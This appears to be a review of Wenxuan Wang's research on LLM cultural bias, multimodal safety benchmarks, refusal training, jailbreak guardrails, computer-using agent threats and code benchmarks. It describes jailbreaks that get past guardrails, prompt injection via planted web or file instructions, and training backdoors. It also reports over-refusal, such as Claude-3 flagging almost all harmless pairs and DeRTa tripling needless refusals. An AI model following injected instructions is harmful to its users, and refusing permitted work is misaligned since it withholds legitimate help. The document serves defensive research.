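For concrete subjects, they asked models to list ten public holidays, songs, books, films, celebrities, heroes, historical events or mountains. They asked each question in English and ten other languages without naming a country, as an ordinary user might. The In-Culture Score is how many of the ten items belong to the language's culture, according to Wikipedia. Thanksgiving earns a point in English but not in Chinese, while New Year's Day earns one in every language.

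ChatGPT averaged 7.3 in English and 1.4 in the other languages. Outside English, the older text-davinci-003 averaged 3.1 and GPT-4 averaged 1.2. ChatGPT's list of holidays in Chinese included Thanksgiving, Halloween, St Patrick's Day and Independence Day on 4 July.

The score is easier to defend for holidays than for mountains or books. Someone who asks in Korean for ten mountains may be happy with Everest, but the method counts that answer as a failure.

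For values and opinions, the researchers gave the models two questionnaires, the World Values Survey and the Political Coordinates Test, in six languages. Each questionnaire places a person or model at a point on a map with two axes. One axis of the values map, for example, runs from traditional to secular values. The distance between a model at (x₁, y₁) and a human average at (x₂, y₂) is:

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

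If English culture did not dominate, the model's Arabic answers should be closer to the average for Arabic speakers than to the average for English speakers. On the values survey, ChatGPT's answers in the five other languages were an average distance of 0.39 from those of the language's speakers and 0.10 from those of English speakers. On the political test, the distances were 0.25 and 0.20, but ChatGPT's Hindi and Indonesian answers were closer to Hindi and Indonesian speakers' answers than to English speakers'.

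Wang and colleagues conclude that cultural dominance was worse in newer GPT models, possibly because most of their safety training was in English. The evidence for this trend is mixed. GPT-4's answers on values were closer to those of English speakers than the older models' answers were, but they were also closer to those of speakers of the other languages, at a distance of 0.31 compared with 0.38 for text-davinci-003.

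They tried two remedies. The first was training on more varied text, which they tested using Baidu's ERNIE, a model trained on Chinese and English in comparable amounts. ERNIE scored 7.6 on the concrete questions in Chinese, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4, and its opinions were closer to those of Chinese speakers on both questionnaires. But the two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the training text caused the difference.

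The second remedy was to name the culture in the question, for example by starting with "In the culture of Chinese". This raised ChatGPT's average in languages other than English from 1.4 to 9.9, so it could already name the relevant holidays and songs but did not do so by default. Asking it to consider the culture of the query language without naming it did not help, because ChatGPT replied that it had no specific culture. Naming the culture had a smaller effect on opinions. The distance to the speakers of the language fell from 0.39 to 0.24 on the values survey and from 0.25 to 0.15 on the political test.

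People can disagree about how far a model should adopt the average opinion of a language's speakers. On average, Arabic-speaking respondents agreed with the survey statement that homosexuality is never justifiable, while ChatGPT strongly disagreed in English, Chinese and Arabic. The study's measure counts this as cultural dominance, but a developer might want the same answer in every language. Wang and colleagues treat the human results as a reference rather than a standard, and note that speakers of one language can belong to many cultures. They also acknowledge that eight kinds of object and two existing surveys cover only part of any culture.

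Later work suggests that language still affects how a model answers. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* describes an Anthropic study of more than 300,000 conversations. The study found that the values Claude expressed differed systematically between languages, but it did not test whether those values matched the speakers' own.

### Images combined with text

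A multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text, and the meaning of an input can depend on the combination. In *Can't See the Forest for the Trees*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models correctly judge the safety of such combinations. Their benchmark, MMSafeAware, has 1,500 image-sentence pairs across 29 scenarios. In 1,000 pairs, the image and the sentence are each harmless alone but unsafe together. In the other 500, at least one part looks unsafe but the whole is harmless, as when a question about building a weapon accompanies a picture from the video game Minecraft. Three annotators checked the pairs, and the researchers discarded 4.7%.

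They then asked nine models whether each sentence was safe given the image. The paper reports accuracy, which gives the following error rates:

| Model | Typical unsafe pairs missed | Attacks missed | Harmless pairs called unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 36.1% | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o | 18.7% | 11.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 13.4% | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.8% | 25.8% | 59.2% |
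| Bard | 26.2% | 38.6% | 71.4% |
| Claude-3 | 0% | 0.9% | 98.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.1% | 2.3% | 94.0% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 13.5% | 4.8% | 86.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 33.9% | 56.1% | 79.5% |
| Humans | 9.3% | 7.2% | 4.8% |

The abstract gives GPT-4V's error rate on harmless pairs as 59.9%, one percentage point more than the detailed results imply. Claude-3 found nearly every unsafe pair only because it called almost everything unsafe. The paper's total score does not show this because it is a plain average of the three accuracies. Claude-3's total of 66.7% was the highest of any model, but a program that always answered "unsafe" would score the same. Humans scored 92.9%.

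The harmless pairs are deliberately misleading, so these rates do not measure how often the models misjudge everyday pictures. Calling a sentence unsafe is also different from refusing to help with it. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, Claude Fable 5.1 without a system prompt refused none of the harmless, ordinary text requests that touched on sensitive subjects.

Models often made errors because they relied on only part of the input. When Wang and colleagues traced one of LLaVA's mistakes, they found that the model had given more weight to words such as "kill" than to the image. They tried three remedies. On the commercial models, they added an instruction to consider the sentence in the context of the image. This raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on harmless pairs from 39.3% to 52.2% without changing its accuracy on unsafe ones. An instruction simply to answer safely lowered its accuracy on harmless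 pairs to 31.2%.

On the open models, they tried a decoding method that gives the image more weight by comparing the model's predictions for the original image and a noisy copy. They also tried further training on examples of step-by-step reasoning about images. Both methods made the models less likely to call harmless pairs unsafe, but usually also made them miss more unsafe pairs. After the extra training, Qwen's accuracy on harmless pairs rose from 13.7% to 35.6%, while its accuracy on unsafe pairs fell from 90.9% to 58.1%. InstructBLIP was the exception and improved on both kinds of pairs.

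## Training experiments, comparisons of safeguards and surveys

At the end of the thesis, Wang set out four directions for later research: the safety of multimodal models, training methods that make LLMs safer, an LLM agent that writes code, and LLMs for medical diagnosis. An agent takes actions, such as running a program or ordering a product, as well as producing text. Wang explained that the doctoral work was mostly testing because computing resources were limited.

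Wang led much of the multimodal work, including the MMSafeAware benchmark and the tests of audio moderation. *DailySafe* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, cites MMSafeAware and covers longer everyday conversations of several turns. Before finishing the thesis, Wang also led Asclepius, a benchmark for medical multimodal models. Other researchers were first authors of the papers on training, safeguards, agents and code described below. Wang contributed to these papers and was a corresponding author on two.

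### Training a model to stop partway

Safety alignment data usually pairs a harmful request with an answer that refuses within its first few words. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024) suspected that models trained on such examples learn to refuse at the start or not at all. Youliang Yuan, of CUHK's Shenzhen campus, led the work, and Wang, Huang and Tu were among the co-authors. The team tested two versions of Meta's LLaMA3 on 800 attack prompts. The smaller version refused 478 times within the first five tokens and only twice later, while the larger one refused 441 times at the start and twice later.

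A model that can refuse only at the start of its answer cannot stop if a request that looked harmless turns out to be harmful. In one of the attacks, the harmful question emerges only as the model completes a piece of code.

Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), uses examples with three parts: a harmful request q, a safe answer s and a harmful answer h. Training minimises the average of this loss:

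loss = −log P(s | q, h₁ … hₖ) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | q, h₁ … hₜ₋₁)

The first term trains the model to continue with the safe answer after the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Because k is random, the switch can come anywhere. The second term trains the model to produce "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer, so an answer of 200 tokens provides 200 examples of stopping, while the first term provides one. Neither term rewards the model for writing the harmful tokens.

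The researchers used 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary examples. They mostly trained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so that earlier training of that kind could not affect the results. They compared DeRTa with ordinary safety training and four other training methods. For safety, they judged by hand the answers to 50 or 200 harmful questions under each of six attacks. For usefulness, they tested mathematics, general knowledge and the ability to follow everyday instructions. The averages for the larger models were:

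| Model | Training | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8×7B | Ordinary safety training | 77.1% | 70.0 |
| Mistral 8×7B | DeRTa | 12.6% | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3-70B | Ordinary safety training | 70.6% | 81.9 |
| LLaMA3-70B | DeRTa | 8.8% | 81.4 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | Meta's own | 34.9% | 89.3 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | Meta's own, then DeRTa | 2.2% | 87.0 |

The figures for Mistral are averages of the paper's results for the individual attacks. The paper's text gives 79.1% and 8.7%, which do not match those results. The claim that DeRTa does not reduce usefulness holds for the first two models, but Meta's finished model lost 2.3 points.

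An experiment like this can isolate a cause, because the researchers can add one part of the method at a time to the same model. With only the harmful openings, the average success rate of attacks on LLaMA3-70B fell from 70.6% to 47.3%, but the code attack still worked 88% of the time. With only the "sorry" training, the average was 14.6% and the code attack worked 28% of the time. Using both lowered these rates to 8.8% and 21.5%. Yuan and colleagues also tried DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another, on the same safe and harmful answers. Practice at stopping in every position helped against the code attack, but DPO did not, so merely including harmful answers in the training data was not enough.

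The main drawback of DeRTa was a sharp rise in needless refusals. On a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python program, LLaMA3-70B refused 18.8% after ordinary safety training and 64.0% after DeRTa. The usefulness scores had barely changed, presumably because few questions about mathematics or general knowledge sound dangerous. Adding 200 harmless questions that sound dangerous to the training data reduced the refusal rate to 18.0%, while the success rate of attacks rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The added questions came from the same collection as the test questions, so this fix may work less well on other kinds of harmless questions.

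Yuan and colleagues also tested the model on crime-related prompts from XSafety, using 200 each in English, French, Spanish, German and Chinese. They report that it stayed safe in all five languages, although its safety training had been in English. They did not test it in Bengali, Japanese or Hindi, where ChatGPT had done worst. The training and tests covered only single exchanges, and they expect the method to extend to longer conversations but had not checked.

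### Comparing guardrails

A company that uses someone else's model often cannot retrain it, but it can add a guardrail, a separate component that screens the model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. Guardrails are related to the older moderation filters that Wang tested for the thesis. Xunguang Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared guardrails that defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety alignment. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of paper that organizes existing research. Xunguang Wang and Zhenlan Ji work at HKUST, and Wenxuan Wang, the third author, is at Renmin. Wenxuan Wang has also co-authored studies of attacks on language models, and the paper cites one of them.

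The researchers classify guardrails by six properties:

| Property | Categories |
|---|---|
| Stage | Before the model reads the prompt, during processing, or after the answer |
| Technique | Fixed rules, a classifier or statistical test, or another LLM |
| Unit examined | Single tokens, a whole prompt or answer, or the conversation |
| Reaction | Checks the text as it stands, or alters it to disable an attack |
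| Access needed | Inputs and outputs only, or the model's internal states too |
| Explanation | Gives grounds for its decision, or does not |

They compare guardrails on security, efficiency and utility. For security, they measure how many attacks get past the guardrail and how many produce a harmful answer. These numbers differ because the model may refuse a request that the guardrail missed. For efficiency, they measure the delay and graphics processor memory that the guardrail adds. For utility, they measure the share of harmless prompts that it blocks.

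They tested nine guardrails, some in two versions, for 13 in total. They tested each one on nine kinds of attack and two sets of harmless prompts, one made up of prompts that only look toxic. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The results below are for guardrails protecting Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The overall rank is based on a combined score for all the criteria.

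| Guardrail | Stage | Attacks that succeeded | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | Before | 13.5% | 13 |
| GuardReasoner | After | 14.1% | 11 |
| WildGuard | Before | 14.3% | 6 |
| GradientCuff | During | 14.8% | 5 |
| SelfDefend (intent version) | Before | 15.0% | 3 |
| WildGuard | After | 15.8% | 4 |
| Prompt Guard | Before | 16.3% | 1 |
| Llama Guard | After | 22.5% | 2 |
| No guardrail | – | 23.7% | – |
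| SmoothLLM | After | 30.3% | 12 |

No guardrail did best on everything. GuardReasoner, an LLM that reasons step by step before it decides, stopped the most attacks when it screened prompts, but it also caused one of the longest delays and used the most memory. Checking the model's answer along with the prompt adds a delay too, but leads to fewer mistakes about harmless requests. WildGuard wrongly blocked more than 10% of the toxic-looking prompts when it checked only the prompt, and less than 5% when it also checked the answer. The direct version of SelfDefend, which looks for harmful passages within a prompt, wrongly blocked 22.1%.

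The overall ranking depends heavily on how Xunguang Wang and colleagues combined these results. They rescaled each of five measures so that the worst guardrail scored 0 and the best scored 1, then averaged the scores. Delay and memory together therefore count for as much as the two security measures. Prompt Guard, a small and fast classifier, comes first although it let through 59.7% of the attacks. GuardReasoner, in the version that stopped the most attacks, comes last, behind SmoothLLM, with which attacks succeeded more often than with no guardrail. The researchers advise choosing a guardrail according to the user's needs.

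One of the security metrics also seems to treat the versions unequally. The versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner that read the answer have the same figure for attacks let through and attacks that succeeded. Attacks that the model itself refused therefore apparently did not count against these versions, though they did count against the versions that read only the prompt.

Such a comparison ranks defences only on the tests chosen. The most difficult attack, which adapts its messages during a conversation, succeeded 91% of the time without a guardrail, 64% against GradientCuff, the best defence against it, and at least 85% against every other guardrail. The seven guardrail versions that screened only the prompt let through between 35% and 100% of 315 harmful prompts in Bengali. Only 4.4% of these prompts succeeded even without a guardrail, because the protected model rarely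 gave a fully harmful answer to them. A model that complied more readily in Bengali would have exposed the weakness. Some defences also did much worse when they protected Vicuna, which has weaker safety alignment of its own.

### Agents that operate computers

*A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents: JARVIS or Ultron?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on the risks of LLM-based systems that read a screen and then click, type or call other programs to complete a task. These agents can do harm through their actions even when their text is harmless. The researchers found more than 700 papers from 2022 onwards and kept 124 for close study. The subtitle refers to a helpful and a hostile AI in Marvel's stories. Ada Chen, Yongjiang Wu and Junyuan Zhang contributed equally, and Wang is the corresponding author.

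They divide an agent into perception, a "brain" that plans and remembers, and action. They sort 16 threats into two groups of eight. Intrinsic threats come from the agent's own weaknesses. It may misread a button, carry out steps in the wrong order, misunderstand what the user wants, invent facts, lose track of a long history, offend social norms, respond too slowly or fill in a command incorrectly. Extrinsic threats come from people who attack or misuse the agent. In a prompt injection, for example, someone places instructions in a web page or file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Attackers can also corrupt its memory or plant a hidden trigger during training. A malicious user can also use the agent to attack a website.

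For each threat, Chen and colleagues record its source, the part of the agent it affects and the situation in which it arises. They also match the threats to 14 kinds of defence, which makes it easy to see where research is thin. Five of the defences address prompt injection, but only one, monitoring the agent's output, addresses sabotage of the host computer or the use of an agent to hack websites.

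The survey also covers how researchers measure safety. The attack success rate counts the cases in which an attack leads to an unsafe result. The attempt rate also counts cases in which the agent tries to follow a harmful instruction but fails to finish, so an agent that often fails to finish can have a low attack success rate and a high attempt rate. Another measure counts only tasks that the agent completes without breaking any rule. Fixed rules can score many tests with few resources but miss behaviour that depends on context, while automatic judges handle context better but are sometimes inconsistent.

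Chen and colleagues find that many agents still misread screens, that many experiments use narrow settings, and that companies publish too little about their safety policies and test results. They call for defences that work together, more realistic tests, audits and ways for people to step in when the stakes are high.

The survey includes no tests of threats or defences and relies mainly on public sources in English. It can therefore map what researchers have published, but it cannot measure how likely or serious each threat is. A threat may have many papers because it is easier to study. Wang also contributed to a 2025 experimental study, led by Jen-tse Huang, of how well teams of LLM agents cope with faulty members. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation in Generative Agent Social Simulations* (2025) cites that study.

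### Standards for code benchmarks

Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* that many of the benchmarks for testing systems like Wang's planned coding agent are badly made. Jialun Cao of HKUST led the paper, which appeared at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference. Wang is a corresponding author, and Lyu, Pinjia He and Shuai Wang are co-authors. It is a position paper, which argues for a change in practice, but it is based on a review of 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025.

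No quality check was reported for about 46% of the benchmarks, no removal of duplicates for 67.1%, and no precaution against data contamination for 79.8%. Two thirds of the evaluations were run only once, although an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. For 38.2%, the prompts were not public, so nobody else could repeat the test exactly.

Another common fault is ignoring code coverage, the share of a program that is run by the tests that decide whether it is correct. If coverage is low, a program with an error in an untested part can still pass. Cao and colleagues found that 82.5% of benchmarks did not consider coverage. The number of new benchmarks with this fault rose from 24 in 2023 to 123 in 2025. Much of the rise reflects the growth of the field, and some practices improved. For instance, the number of benchmarks with manual checks rose from 84 in 2024 to 193 in 2025.

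For these percentages, annotators counted a precaution as absent unless the paper explicitly stated it, so some benchmark builders may have taken precautions without mentioning them. Some of the statistics refer to 572 benchmarks instead of 672, apparently because they come from an earlier version of the review.

As a remedy, Cao and colleagues propose How2Bench, a checklist of 55 items: four on design, 19 on construction, 12 on evaluation, ten on analysis and ten on release. They ask builders to explain what ability they want to measure and why existing benchmarks are not enough. Builders should then check that the data fit that purpose, remove duplicates, look for contamination and review the items by hand. When testing models, they should include a representative range, repeat the runs and record the settings. Finally, they should remove private information and publish the data, prompts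 and results under a clear licence.

Cao and colleagues accept that rigour slows research down, which matters in a field that moves quickly, but they argue that unreliable results do more harm in the long run. They rate each of the 55 items as highly important, important or optional, and do not expect every benchmark to meet them all.

Cao and colleagues also surveyed 49 researchers, about half of whom had built code benchmarks. All agreed that a checklist would improve quality, but 16% did not know that data needed cleaning, and more than 40% thought it unimportant to record the hardware and software used. Lack of time therefore only partly explains poor benchmarks. Cao and colleagues suggest that most of the checklist could also apply to benchmarks for question answering and multimodal models, which Wang had built earlier.
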